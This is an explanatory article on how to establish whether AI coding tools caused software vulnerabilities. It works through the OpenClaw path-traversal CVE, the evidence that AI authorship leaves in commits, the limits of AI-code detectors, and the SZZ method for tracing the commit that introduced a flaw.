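# How to establish that AI-generated code caused a security vulnerability or incident

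## What it means to say that an AI tool caused a vulnerability

AI coding tools write or change software source code from instructions in ordinary language. Some suggest a few lines at a time inside an editor, while others, usually called agents, carry out whole tasks and edit many files. Like human programmers, these tools make mistakes. Some of the mistakes are vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use to, for example, read private data or run commands on someone else's machine. Researchers now keep public lists of vulnerabilities that an AI tool contributed to. *Vibe Security Radar*, a tracker run by Georgia Tech's security laboratory SSLab, listed 78 on 24 March 2026, after a scan of 46,831 security notices.

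Whether AI caused all 78 flaws in such a list depends on what "caused" means. The word has several meanings here, and in real cases a flaw can fit one of them but not another.

### From a commit to an incident

A vulnerability begins as a change to source code. Developers keep their code in a version-control system, most often Git, which stores each change as a commit with its author, date and a short message. The commit that first adds the flaw is the introducing commit. The flaw harms nobody until the developers publish a release that contains it and people install that release. Somebody may notice the flaw days or years later. If the finder tells the developers, they write a fix commit, publish a new version and usually issue an advisory, a notice that describes the flaw and the affected versions. An authorised body may also list the flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities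 under a CVE number. Many flaws never lead to an incident such as a breach or an outage. For that to happen, an attacker has to find a system that still runs the flawed version and exploit it.

CVE-2026-22171, a vulnerability in OpenClaw, is a fairly ordinary example. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets people run AI agents through their chat services, and one of its plugins connects it to Feishu, a workplace chat service also sold as Lark. Feishu identifies each picture or file in a chat by a string of characters called a media key. The plugin downloaded the file to the computer's temporary folder and named it using a fixed prefix, the time and the media key exactly as it arrived. A key can contain the characters `../`, which in a file path mean "go up one folder". The first fix commit, *Feishu: harden temp media download paths*, includes a test with the key `a/../../../../pwned.txt`.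 On a machine whose temporary folder is `/tmp`, the flawed line turns that key into `/pwned.txt`, a file in the top folder of the disk. An attacker who controls the key can therefore choose where OpenClaw writes the file, within the program's permissions. This weakness is called path traversal, and its number in the standard list of software weaknesses is CWE-22. The fix replaces the key in the file name with a random identifier.

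The flaw entered the official catalogue six weeks after the code was committed. Yifeng Wang committed the code on 5 February 2026, in a change titled "replace built-in SDK with community plugin". According to Vibe Security Radar's *CVE-2026-22171* (2026), the commit has a co-author line that names Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, so the tracker links the flaw to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The plugin's next release came on 7 February, according to *@openclaw/feishu*, a list of its releases from the security company Snyk. Sean Nejad reported the flaw, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.19. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-22171* (2026), the official catalogue entry, gives 21 February as the date the flaw became public; the entry itself appeared on 18 March. VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE number, had reserved it on 6 January, a month before Wang committed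 the code.

The official entry names the reporter, the type of weakness and three fix commits. It has no field for the commit that introduced the flaw or for who or what wrote the code. OSV's *GHSA-vj3g-5px3-gr46* (2026), a copy of the advisory in an open vulnerability database, gives the version that introduced the flaw as unknown. OSV's *CVE-2026-22171* (2026) lists every release back to v0.1.0 as affected, although the flawed file did not exist in OpenClaw before 5 February. The records also differ on severity. The advisory scores the flaw 6.9 out of 10 and lists the harm as a loss of data secrecy, while VulnCheck scores it 8.8 and lists the harm as mainly to data integrity. VulnCheck's description seems better, because the flaw lets an attacker write files. Anyone who wants to connect a CVE to an AI tool has to look for evidence outside these records. The Georgia Tech tracker, for example,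 works back from the fix to the commit that introduced the flaw and looks there for traces of a tool.

No incident is known to have resulted from this vulnerability. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked its exploitation as "none" on the day the entry appeared. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the tracker, says of its findings in general, "The vulnerabilities we found lead to breaches" (*Bad Vibes*, a Georgia Tech news item). Some vulnerabilities do, but blaming an AI tool for a breach requires showing both that the tool caused the flaw and that the attackers came in through that flaw rather than by another route. One also has to ask why the victim was still running the flawed version if a fix was out.

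### Four claims that news reports run together

Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported that at least 35 CVEs disclosed in March 2026 were the "direct result" of AI-generated code, up from 15 in February and six in January, and that tools like Claude Code were "flooding software" with new vulnerabilities. A reader could take any of four claims from this:

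1. The developers used an AI tool in the project.
2. The tool wrote the flawed lines.
3. The flaw would not exist if the developers had not used the tool.
4. AI tools raise the rate of flaws in software generally.

These claims need different evidence, and proving one does not prove the next. In the case of CVE-2026-22171, the commit names the tool, so the use of a tool is hardly in doubt.

Claude may not have written the two lines of code. The co-author line applies to the whole commit, which brought in a plugin that OpenClaw describes as community maintained, by a user called m1heng. Vibe Security Radar used a language model, GPT-5.4, to examine the case. The model found that OpenClaw's earlier built-in code had streamed the media without putting the key into a file path, and it returned the verdict "confirmed". This is good evidence that the flaw was new to OpenClaw, but weaker evidence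 that Claude wrote the code, because m1heng or someone else could have written it earlier in the plugin's own repository and Claude may only have helped to move it. Snyk lists a release of the plugin on 4 February, the day before the commit. Time zones could account for the one-day difference, and that release might have had different contents, but the date is a reason to check whether the code existed elsewhere before the commit.

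No list of cases can establish the claim about rates, however carefully someone has checked each one. That requires knowing how much code the tools wrote and how many flaws a comparable amount of other code contains. Zhao makes part of this point in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. The tracker had then linked 74 of some 50,000 vulnerabilities to AI, or about 0.15 per cent, while Claude Code alone appeared in more than 4 per cent of public commits on GitHub. Treating that count as a rate would imply that AI code is far safer than human code, which Zhao does not find credible. He attributes the low count to blind spots in detection. He is right to reject the inference, and the same caution applies to the alarming inference from a rise in cases. A rise from six to 35 in two months could mean that the tools' code got worse, but also that people used the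 tools more, that they left their co-author lines switched on more often, or that researchers were looking harder at a few popular projects.

### The answer depends on the alternative

When most people say that AI caused a flaw, they mean that the flaw would not exist without the tool. Philosophers and epidemiologists call this a counterfactual claim because it compares what happened with something that did not happen. The claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies what would have happened instead.

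In the case of CVE-2026-22171, nobody knows whether the flaw would exist if Yifeng Wang had written the same plugin by hand. Vibe Security Radar notes that a human later reworked the code and wrote the same bug again, so a person could make the mistake, but that person was working from the flawed version, and people who rework code tend to keep its patterns. If Wang had used another company's tool, the answer would depend on what that tool tends to write, which one can at least test. If OpenClaw had never replaced its built-in code, this flaw would almost certainly not exist, because the old code never put the key into a path. And if the two lines were already in the community plugin, and Wang had copied the plugin in without any AI help, the flaw would still exist.

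For the same pair of lines, the answer can therefore be "almost certainly yes", "nobody knows" or "no", depending on the comparison. No further fact about the lines would settle which answer is right, so the person asking has to choose the comparison. Some comparisons make it much easier to blame the tool. If the alternative is that the feature never gets built, then any tool that helped build it counts as a cause of every flaw in it, even if the tool writes better code than any person.

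An example with invented numbers shows how much this choice matters. Suppose that AI code and human code both contain one vulnerability per 10,000 lines. A team writes 100,000 lines a year by hand, but 200,000 with an AI tool, and so produces 20 vulnerabilities a year with the tool. How many of the 20 are due to the tool?

| What would have happened without the tool | Lines | Vulnerabilities | Extra with the tool |
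|---|---|---|---|
| The team works by hand for the same year and leaves half the features unbuilt | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| The team builds all the same features by hand, over two years | 200,000 | 20 | 0 |
| The team uses a better tool, with one vulnerability per 12,500 lines | 200,000 | 16 | 4 |

All three answers are correct, but they are useful to different people. The first row matters to those who patch what the team ships, because they face twice as many flaws as before, even though the code is no worse line for line. The second is useful to a developer deciding whether to have the tool write a given function, and the third to someone choosing between two tools. It would be a mistake to present the ten extra flaws in the first row as evidence that AI writes worse code, because the example assumes that it doesn't.

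In the second row, the number of extra vulnerabilities is zero, but the tool may still have caused some of the 20. A team writing by hand would also have made 20 mistakes, but probably not the same ones in the same places. So any particular flaw may well not have existed without the tool, even though the total would have been no lower. Epidemiologists distinguish between individual causation, which concerns one case, and population causation, which concerns the number of cases in a group.

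A tool can also increase the total number of flaws without anyone being able to tell which ones it caused. Suppose the tool's code has 24 flaws, and the same features written by hand would have had 20. A good comparison of many projects could detect a difference of that size even if nobody could identify the four extra flaws. At least four of the 24 must be flaws that hand-written code would not have had. The number could be ten if the tool also prevented six flaws that people would have made, or all 24 if it prevented all 20. The comparison gives only the net effect. Inspecting the flaws one by one can't give the net effect, because it misses the flaws that the tool prevented.

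### Why drug safety is a useful model

Doctors and regulators have worked on a similar problem for decades. Before a medicine goes on sale, its maker runs trials that compare patients who take it with patients who do not. Trials are too small to catch rare harms, so monitoring, called pharmacovigilance, continues after approval. Much of it relies on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, patients and companies send in cases where someone took a medicine and something bad happened. These reports have no control group and no count of the people who took the medicine and stayed well.

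Vulnerability databases also lack both the AI-written code that works safely and a matched set of hand-written code for comparison, because they contain only flaws that somebody found and chose to publish. The 46,831 notices that the Georgia Tech tracker scanned are a count of known vulnerabilities, so we cannot learn from them how many commits AI tools wrote.

How common the harm is without the suspected cause also matters. Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in the 1950s, caused limb defects that were otherwise so rare that a handful of cases was enough to make doctors suspect the drug. A heart attack in a patient on a new painkiller is much harder to attribute to the drug, since people also have heart attacks without it. Path traversal is like the heart attack in this respect. Programmers were making this mistake long before AI tools existed, so a single case is weak evidence that an AI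 tool caused it.

Drug safety specialists use two terms for the distinction that the news reports blur. An adverse event is any harm that happens to a patient after taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it, and many such events are coincidences. An adverse reaction is a harmful response that there is reason to suspect the medicine caused. In software, a vulnerability in a project whose developers used an AI tool corresponds to an adverse event. Calling it the "direct result" of the tool is like calling it an adverse reaction, and requires an argument. Drug safety specialists make that argument for single cases with structured questionnaires called causality scales, and they use statistics to look for patterns across thousands of reports.

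The analogy is weak in some places, partly in ways that make software easier to investigate. A doctor cannot return a patient to the state before the first dose to see what happens without the drug. Code is preserved, so investigators can read the flawed lines, recover the project as it stood the day before the commit, and give the same task to the tool again, or to a person, as often as they like. *Feishu* shows which two lines were at fault and what replaced them, and few doctors have such direct evidence about a damaged liver.

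Reports about a medicine add up over the years because it stays the same substance for as long as it is on the market. AI tools change within weeks, which also makes the software problem harder. The commit behind CVE-2026-22171 lists Claude Opus 4.5, and by early March commits to the same plugin listed Claude Opus 4.6. Evidence about the older model may not hold for the newer one, and by the time there are enough cases to judge a version, most of its users may have stopped using it.

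Developers also shape the code that an AI tool gives them, whereas patients take a tablet as the factory made it. A developer prompts the tool, keeps some of its output, edits it and decides whether to merge it. Other developers may rewrite it later, as one did with the Feishu code. Even a perfect record of which lines the tool wrote would therefore not show how much of the flaw to attribute to the tool and how much to the people who asked for the code and let it through.

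## Finding out whether AI wrote the code

Before epidemiologists can study the effects of a suspected cause, they have to measure exposure, meaning who came into contact with it. Patients usually have a prescription on file, but code has no such record because Git stores who committed a change and not how that person produced it. A function looks the same in the history whether the developer typed it, accepted it from an autocomplete tool or pasted it from a chat window.

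Investigators therefore infer exposure from traces, and they can miss code that an AI tool wrote or credit a tool with code that a person wrote. A method's recall is the share of AI-written code it finds, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written code it labels as AI.

### Traces in the project history

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million Git repositories, for traces of AI agents. They used snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026 and sorted the traces into four types. They then labelled 495 examples by hand to see how often each kind of search was right.

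| Type of trace | Example | Correct hits, October 2025 | Correct hits, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot account: the agent commits under its own name and address | OpenHands | 100% | 100% |
| Message signature: a co-author line or a stock phrase in the commit message | "Generated by Replit" | 75% | 91% |
| Author-name suffix: the developer's name with the tool's name added | "(aider)" | 79% | 87% |
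| Configuration file: instructions for the tool, kept in the project | `CLAUDE.md`, `.cursorrules` | not checked | 92% |

The number of commits found depends heavily on which traces are searched for. A search for Claude Code's bot account in the October 2025 snapshot finds 28,154 commits. Including signatures in commit messages raises the total to 850,157, so the bot account alone finds 3.3 per cent of the total. Even the larger number is a minimum, because it excludes commits with no trace, and nobody knows how many of those there are. In the first snapshot, 28,909 projects had configuration files for Cursor, an AI code editor, but the search found no commits that could be attributed to it.

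A bot account is the strongest of the four traces, but it is still only a declaration. Git does not check identities, so anyone can put any author name or co-author line in a commit. For this reason, *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI-associated security fixes, treats both bot names and co-author lines as "declared agent participation". Names can also match by accident. Some of the false hits that Khosravani and Mockus found were people named Claude. But few developers have a motive to credit an AI tool falsely, so a signature is usually good evidence that a tool took part.

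A signature covers the whole commit, so it is weaker evidence about particular lines, as in the OpenClaw case. Khosravani and Mockus judged that the agent was the main author in 139 of 146 correctly identified message signatures, and that in the other seven a person had written the commit and credited the tool. But they based this on the commit messages and the projects' addresses, which don't show who wrote what. They recommend reading such commits as "agent-touched".

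A configuration file is even weaker evidence, because it shows that someone prepared the project for a tool but not that anyone used it. In the April 2026 snapshot, 63.6 per cent of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file also had a commit with a Claude signature. The developers of the other projects may have used Claude without leaving a signature, or may not have used it at all.

Developers sometimes credit an AI tool in a code comment. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched public code on GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and treated everything from the comment to the end of the file as AI-generated. Unlike a commit signature, a comment points to a specific part of a file. But this method mislabels any human-written code that follows the AI-generated part, and it misses AI-generated code that developers didn't credit to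 a tool.

### How signatures go missing

Most signatures are default settings that users can change. Claude Code adds a co-author line with the name of the model, and VelvetShark, a personal website, explains how to remove it by adding `"attribution": false` to the settings. Claude Code therefore signs reliably only for users who keep the default, although Hanqing Zhao of the Georgia Tech tracker told Infosecurity Magazine that it "always leaves a signature". The command-line version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also signs by default, and according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026), users can substitute their own text or turn the line off with an empty string.

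Default settings can also credit an AI tool on commits it didn't contribute to. Microsoft's code editor VS Code began to add its AI assistant Copilot as a co-author of commits, and heise online's *WTF* reported complaints from users that it did so even when they had not used Copilot. Microsoft changed this default in three consecutive releases. A jump in Copilot-signed commits around those releases may therefore be unrelated to how much code Copilot wrote.

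Some signatures disappear when developers merge their work. On GitHub, contributors usually propose changes in a pull request, which can contain many commits. Maintainers often "squash" these into one commit with a new message, which may omit the co-author lines. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by AI agents. Codex had 814,522 pull requests in AIDev but only 843 commits that they could identify, while Claude Code had 5,137 pull requests and 850,157 commits. They attribute the low Codex commit count to squashing, but their search terms may account for some of it. They searched for "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli", and neither phrase matches `Co-authored-by: Codex`, the line that the command-line tool added by default as of March 2026.

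Projects also have their own rules on disclosing AI use. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for AI agents. Among those with rules on commit messages, 7.4 per cent forbid crediting the AI and 3.5 per cent require it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) found that 48.8 per cent of the AI policies of popular open-source projects require disclosure, but the policies differ on where it should go. RustPython asks for an `Assisted-by` line and rules out `Co-authored-by`, so a search for co-author lines will miss AI use by contributors who follow its policy. According to *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), another project, picoclaw, asks contributors to say whether the AI wrote all, most or little of the code. That is far more informative than a co-author line, but contributors put it in the pull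 request, so it may not appear in the Git history.

Where projects have no rules on disclosing AI use, disclosure depends on habit. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) looked at student projects from a prototyping course. Students named AI tools in their README files, but a search of their commits (181,555 in the raw data) found no co-author lines from coding agents. By contrast, *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) describes a project in which half of the commits made in 2026 disclose AI use. One maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclose it, so comparing that project's commits with and without disclosures would mostly mean comparing one person's work with everyone else's.

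### Detecting AI work without a signature

If the signature is gone, the commit may still show signs of AI authorship. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established GitHub projects. They used accounts and signatures to label the commits of five agents, then removed the signatures, trained detectors on some of the projects and tested them on the rest. Their best detector, which weighs the words in the commit message and the changed code, reached an AUC of 0.859. This means it scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human commit about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

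But this detector's precision, the share of the commits it flagged that were by agents, was only 33.2 per cent. A detector can rank commits well and still be wrong about most of those it flags because precision, unlike AUC, depends on how common agent commits are.

In the test, agents had made 5.9 per cent of the commits. Out of 10,000 commits, then, 590 are by agents and 9,410 by people. The detector has a recall of 49.7 per cent, so it flags 293 of the 590. Its published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 6.3 per cent, which sounds low, but 6.3 per cent of 9,410 is another 590 commits. So the detector flags 883 commits and is right about 293 of them. Bayes' rule puts this in general form:

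precision = (recall × AI share) ÷ (recall × AI share + false-positive rate × human share)

With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 89 per cent in a sample where agents had made half the commits. Many tests of AI detectors use such balanced samples, so their results look much better than those an investigator would get in a real project. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that an agent made the commit by about eight. That helps an investigator who already has other reasons to suspect an agent, but it is not enough when the odds start at one to 16.

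The true precision could be somewhat higher, because some of the "human" commits may be agent commits that nobody signed. Horikawa and colleagues say they do not know which way such errors bias their results.

The detector also relies mostly on the length of the commit message, which is little help to an investigator who wants to know who wrote two particular lines. In the typical project, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human message has ten. With the code change and no message, the best detector reached an AUC of only 0.716. Its AUC for Claude Code commits fell from 0.860 to 0.600 when Horikawa and colleagues compared them with human commits of similar size from the same project, language and month. With the code change alone, its AUC in that comparison was 0.533, barely better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

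GPT-6 Sol, a larger OpenAI language model, did about as well as the word-based detector on a sample of 4,000 commits, with an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, the word-based detector was barely better than chance at identifying Claude Code commits, with an AUC of 0.524. Performance can also fall over time. A different model, trained only on commits from June 2025, had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025 and 0.61 in May 2026. The fall coincided with a drop in the number of Copilot commits that contained the tool's standard merge text.

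Misclassification can also hide real differences in safety. Suppose that agent commits contain two vulnerabilities per 1,000 and human commits contain one, and that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to vulnerabilities. Two-thirds of the flagged commits are human, so the flagged group has 1.33 vulnerabilities per 1,000 commits, while the unflagged group has 1.03. A researcher who relied on the detector would conclude that agent commits have a 29 per cent higher vulnerability rate, when the true difference is 100 per cent. Signatures distort the comparison less, because they seldom name a tool wrongly. If agents made 30 per cent of the commits and signed half of them, the signed commits would have two vulnerabilities per 1,000 and the unsigned ones 1.18, an apparent difference of 70 per cent.

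### A detector that finds AI code everywhere

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector to estimate how much code AI tools write. The study covers the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025 and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. It reports that the share of files written by AI ranged from 25.4 per cent for Java to 45.4 per cent for TypeScript.

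Wang and colleagues' detector combines five existing detectors of AI-written text. If the most precise of the five gives more than 90 per cent confidence that AI wrote a file, the file counts as AI-written. Otherwise, the detector compares a weighted average of the five scores with a threshold. Wang and colleagues report that recall rose from 0.722 to 0.997 when they left out the first step. That is hard to reconcile with their description, because the first step can only add AI labels, so leaving it out should never increase recall.

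The data for choosing the detector's components and testing it consisted of about 40,000 human-written files and as many AI-written ones. The human files come from commits made between 2008 and 2010, before language models could write code. The AI files come from 11 language models that were given 165 programming tasks. On the held-out test data, the detector had a precision of 0.716 and a recall of 0.722.

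These two numbers give the false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 AI files, the detector flags 722. The test data contain equally many human files, so a precision of 0.716 means that the detector also flags about 286 out of every 1,000 human files. At this false-positive rate, the detector would flag nearly 29 per cent of the files in a project with no AI code.

Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use a formula called the Rogan-Gladen correction:

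true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

For TypeScript, this is (0.454 − 0.286) ÷ (0.722 − 0.286), or about 39 per cent. Some of the other results make no sense as shares.

| Files | Share flagged as AI | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 45.4% | 39% |
| C# | 45.4% | 38% |
| C | 27.3% | −3% |
| Java | 25.4% | −7% |
| Core program logic, all languages | 34.5% | 13% |
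| Tests, all languages | 22.3% | −15% |
| Configuration and data, all languages | 9.7% | −44% |

The correction assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rate in real projects as on the test data. The negative shares show that this cannot be true in every case. If the detector wrongly flagged 29 per cent of human-written configuration files, it could not have flagged only 9.7 per cent of all configuration files. So the corrected numbers are not good estimates of AI use either, including the plausible-looking 39 per cent for TypeScript. They do show that the published rates depend heavily on error rates that nobody has measured for this code.

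The error rates are likely to differ. Wang and colleagues left configuration files and documentation out of the human test data, then reported AI rates for both. Their ten test languages do not include C or TypeScript. Microsoft released TypeScript in 2012, so the human data, which dates from 2008 to 2010, could not have included it. The human and AI test files also differ in more than authorship. The human files are about 15 years older, come from large projects rather than set tasks, and include less web and application code (26 per cent, compared with 56 per cent of the AI files). A detector could therefore do fairly well on the test by recognising modern web code. It would then wrongly flag modern human code more often than the test suggests, and the true AI shares would be lower still.

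The trend over time also gives reason to doubt the detector. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60 to 68 per cent throughout 2022, around 55 per cent in 2023 and 2024, and about 65 per cent in 2025. But ChatGPT only came out in late 2022, and coding agents spread in 2025. It is hard to believe that AI tools contributed as much before those events as after them. A simple check would be to run the detector on code committed to the same 1,000 projects in 2019. Nearly everything it flagged would be a false positive, so the result would be a much better guide to its errors on modern human code.

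The weakness matters most for the CVE-linked changes. The detector attributed less than 25 per cent of the vulnerabilities to AI. A detector with a false-positive rate of 29 per cent could produce that result even if AI had introduced none of them. AI tools surely introduced some, but the detector's labels can't show how many or which ones. The paper's comparisons between AI-written and human-written flaws, such as how attackers reach them, depend on the same labels.

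### Why raw counts cannot rank the tools

Trackers that rely on signatures avoid most of these false positives, but they can make one tool look more dangerous than another only because its users leave the signature on more often. Suppose two tools each write 100,000 commits and introduce 100 vulnerabilities. Users of the first tool leave the signature on 90 per cent of its commits, and users of the second on 3 per cent. If signing has nothing to do with safety, a tracker will count about 90 vulnerabilities for the first tool and three for the second, so the first will look thirty times as dangerous even though the two are equally safe.

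These numbers are invented, but real tools differ this much in how visible they are. The Register reported that the Georgia Tech tracker attributed 35 CVEs to AI tools in March 2026: 27 to Claude Code, four to GitHub Copilot, two to Devin and one each to Aether and Cursor. Claude Code signs its commits by default, but Copilot's inline suggestions, as Zhao pointed out to Infosecurity Magazine, leave no trace. The tracker's counts therefore can't establish how dangerous Claude Code is compared with the other tools.

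The ranking of tools also changes with the kind of trace. Claude Code is far ahead of Codex in commits but far behind it in pull requests. In the code comments that Schreiber and Tippe searched in February 2024, ChatGPT had 75,611 hits and Amazon's CodeWhisperer had 525. Some of that gap reflects how many people used each tool, but some may reflect how readily they said so, and the counts are not enough to separate the two.

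Zhao estimates that the true number of AI-linked vulnerabilities is five to ten times what the tracker finds. Even if he is right, multiplying every tool's count by the same factor would not change the ranking, and the factor is surely much larger for a tool that seldom signs its commits. It is better to divide each tool's count by its number of signed commits. In the invented example, both tools then have a rate of one vulnerability per 1,000 commits (90 in 90,000 and three in 3,000). This works only if a tool's signed commits carry the same risk as its other commits, and the second tool's rate would be based on just three cases.

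### Recording authorship at the time of the commit

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that tools should record attribution when they make the commit, because detectors cannot recover it afterwards. The Linux kernel developers already have a rule of this kind. Their documentation page *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors who used AI to add the line `Assisted-by: LLM`, where LLM stands for large language model.

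Until July 2026 the line had to name the tool and the version of the model. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, removed both, arguing that they gave AI companies free advertising and added little useful information. Corbet (2026), replying to an earlier draft on the kernel's mailing list, recalled that the names were there so developers could find a model's commits if it turned out to be prone to a certain type of security flaw. He would not guess whether that would prove useful. Without the names, developers can still see from the kernel's history that AI took part in a flawed commit, but they can no longer use it to compare tools.

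Many contributors ignore the rule. LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, counted 31 tagged commits in version 7.0 of the kernel, released in April 2026. By the first test release of version 7.2, Corbet found 706, about 5 per cent of the total, but still described widespread disregard for the rule. The increase may reflect more AI use, more consistent tagging, or both.

Other formats would record more. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification published for comment in January, is a format for recording whether AI or a person made each contribution, along with the model and the conversation that led to the code. It is meant to work with any company's tools. Ryabitsev (2026) suggested a smaller change on the kernel's mailing list: a tag listing what the model did, such as `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Either would help with a case like the OpenClaw plugin.

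## Tracing a vulnerability to the change that introduced it

An AI signature on a commit is evidence that the tool caused a vulnerability only if that commit introduced the flaw. Advisories seldom identify that commit, but many link to the fix, so most methods start from the fix and work backwards through the project's history.

### The SZZ algorithm

The best-known method, SZZ, is named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. They assumed that the lines a fix removes or changes were wrong, so the commit that last wrote those lines before the fix introduced the bug.

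This invented ten-line file comes from a website that stores pictures. The letter before each line stands for the commit that last changed it. A developer wrote commit A by hand. Commit B came later, and a co-author line in its message names an AI tool.

```
A   1  FOLDER = "/srv/uploads/"
A   2
A   3  def read_logo():
A   4      with open(FOLDER + "logo.png", "rb") as f:
A   5          return f.read()
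A   6
B   7  def save_upload(name, data):
B   8      path = FOLDER + name
B   9      with open(path, "wb") as f:
B  10          f.write(data)
```

Line 8 has the same weakness as the OpenClaw plugin. A visitor who names a picture `../index.html` makes the program write to `/srv/index.html`, outside the upload folder. The developers notice this and replace line 8 with `path = FOLDER + random_name()`. SZZ finds the origin of the flaw in four steps:

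1. Find the fix commit. The advisory may link to it. Otherwise, one can search the commit messages for the CVE number or for the word "fix".
2. List the lines that the fix removed or changed. Here that is only line 8.
3. Take the file as it was just before the fix and run `git blame` on those lines. As *SZZ Unleashed* (2019) explains, this command shows which commit and author last modified each line. For line 8 it shows commit B.
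4. Return every commit that turns up. A fix that changes many lines can lead to many commits.

In this example, SZZ correctly identifies commit B, which has an AI signature, so an investigator would attribute the flaw to the tool. The procedure takes seconds, but it often goes wrong because it doesn't consider what the code does.

### Where SZZ fails

Suppose the developers keep line 8 and insert a check above it that rejects any name containing `..`. This fix deletes no lines, so `git blame` has no old line to look up and SZZ returns no commit. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) manually traced 557 recent fixes for C and C++ flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Of these fixes, 87 (16 per cent) deleted no lines.

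*PR-SZZ* (2022) describes some variants of SZZ that trace every line in the code block around the addition, but this is likely to bring in commits that did not introduce the vulnerability. Qi and colleagues' method, D-SZZ, identifies the variable that the new check concerns and traces only the next statement that uses it. In the example, the check concerns `name`, which is next used on line 8, and tracing that line leads to commit B again.

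People often complain that AI agents leave out checks. In Georgia Tech's news item, Hanqing Zhao calls missing authentication a design flaw: "When an agent builds something without authentication, that's not a typo." Developers usually fix a missing login check by adding one, so plain SZZ will miss many of the flaws that people worry about most with agents.

Even when a fix removes a line, the line may be harmless. Qi and colleagues give an example from ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server, where developers fixed a memory overflow by adding a condition to an existing `if` statement. Git records this as one line removed and one added, so SZZ traces the vulnerability to the commit that last changed the old `if`. But the dangerous statement comes later, where the program uses a length it hasn't properly checked.

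Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, causes a different error. Suppose commit C renames `path` to `target` in the example before anyone notices the flaw. `git blame` will show commit C for line 8, although C did not make the program less safe. To get past such changes, a variant called V-SZZ looks for a similar line in the version before the blamed commit. It continues back through the history until the best match has a similarity below 0.75.

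This rule can end the search too early, as it did with CVE-2018-1322, a flaw in the identity-management program Apache Syncope. The program had a list of fields that users could not search by, but the list left out the answers to security questions. *MAS-SZZ* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that V-SZZ stopped at a commit that had expanded the list from two fields to five, because the earlier version of the line looked too different. The two-field list had also left out the security answers, so the flaw was older than that commit.

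`git blame` shows the latest change to a line, so SZZ can stop at a commit made after the vulnerability was introduced. In most established projects, the oldest code predates AI agents, while recent edits increasingly come from them. This error will therefore more often attribute a person's mistake to an agent than the reverse.

*Agents on the Patch Path* looks for traces of agents on fix commits, where a signature indicates who helped repair a flaw but is no evidence of who introduced it. However, if an agent's fix is incomplete and a second fix rewrites the agent's lines, SZZ will start from the second fix and identify the agent's attempted repair as the origin of the flaw.

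Squash merges can remove AI signatures, but they can also attach them to code that a person wrote. Suppose a pull request contains nine commits by a person and one in which an agent corrected a spelling mistake. If the maintainer squashes them into one commit and keeps the agent's co-author line, `git blame` will trace every line in the pull request to a commit with an AI signature. An investigator can sometimes recover the ten original commits from the pull request on GitHub.

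Pull requests are also a problem when they contain the fix. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) found that SZZ was much more precise when the fix was a single commit than when it was a set of commits, probably because some commits in a set are unrelated to the bug.

The hardest cases involve two changes that are each harmless alone. Suppose a person wrote `save_upload` years ago, and only the website's own code called it, always with safe names. An agent then adds an upload form that passes the visitor's file name to the old function. The vulnerability exists only because the form lets visitors choose the name and the function doesn't check it. The fix changes line 8, which the person wrote, so SZZ traces the vulnerability to the person's change rather than the agent's.

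When a flaw would not exist without both an earlier and a later commit, naming either one alone as the cause is not quite right. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) found four such cases among 79 bugs in Java programs. In each case, the same test passed just before the later commit, failed after it and passed again after the fix. Repeating a test in this way is a good way to establish when a program began to misbehave, and an investigator could use an attack in place of the test. It does not settle how to divide responsibility between the two commit authors.

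The introducing commit and its fix may also change different files. Kondo and colleagues cite a study of the Linux kernel in which more than 13 per cent of the introducing commits had no file in common with their fix. For example, a developer might rename a function and forget to update a file that calls it. The fix changes the calling file, so blaming lines in that file will not lead to the commit that renamed the function.

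### How often the trace is right

To measure accuracy, researchers compare a method's answers with introducing commits that people have identified. Here precision is the share of returned commits that are right, and recall the share of true introducing commits found. F1 combines them into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

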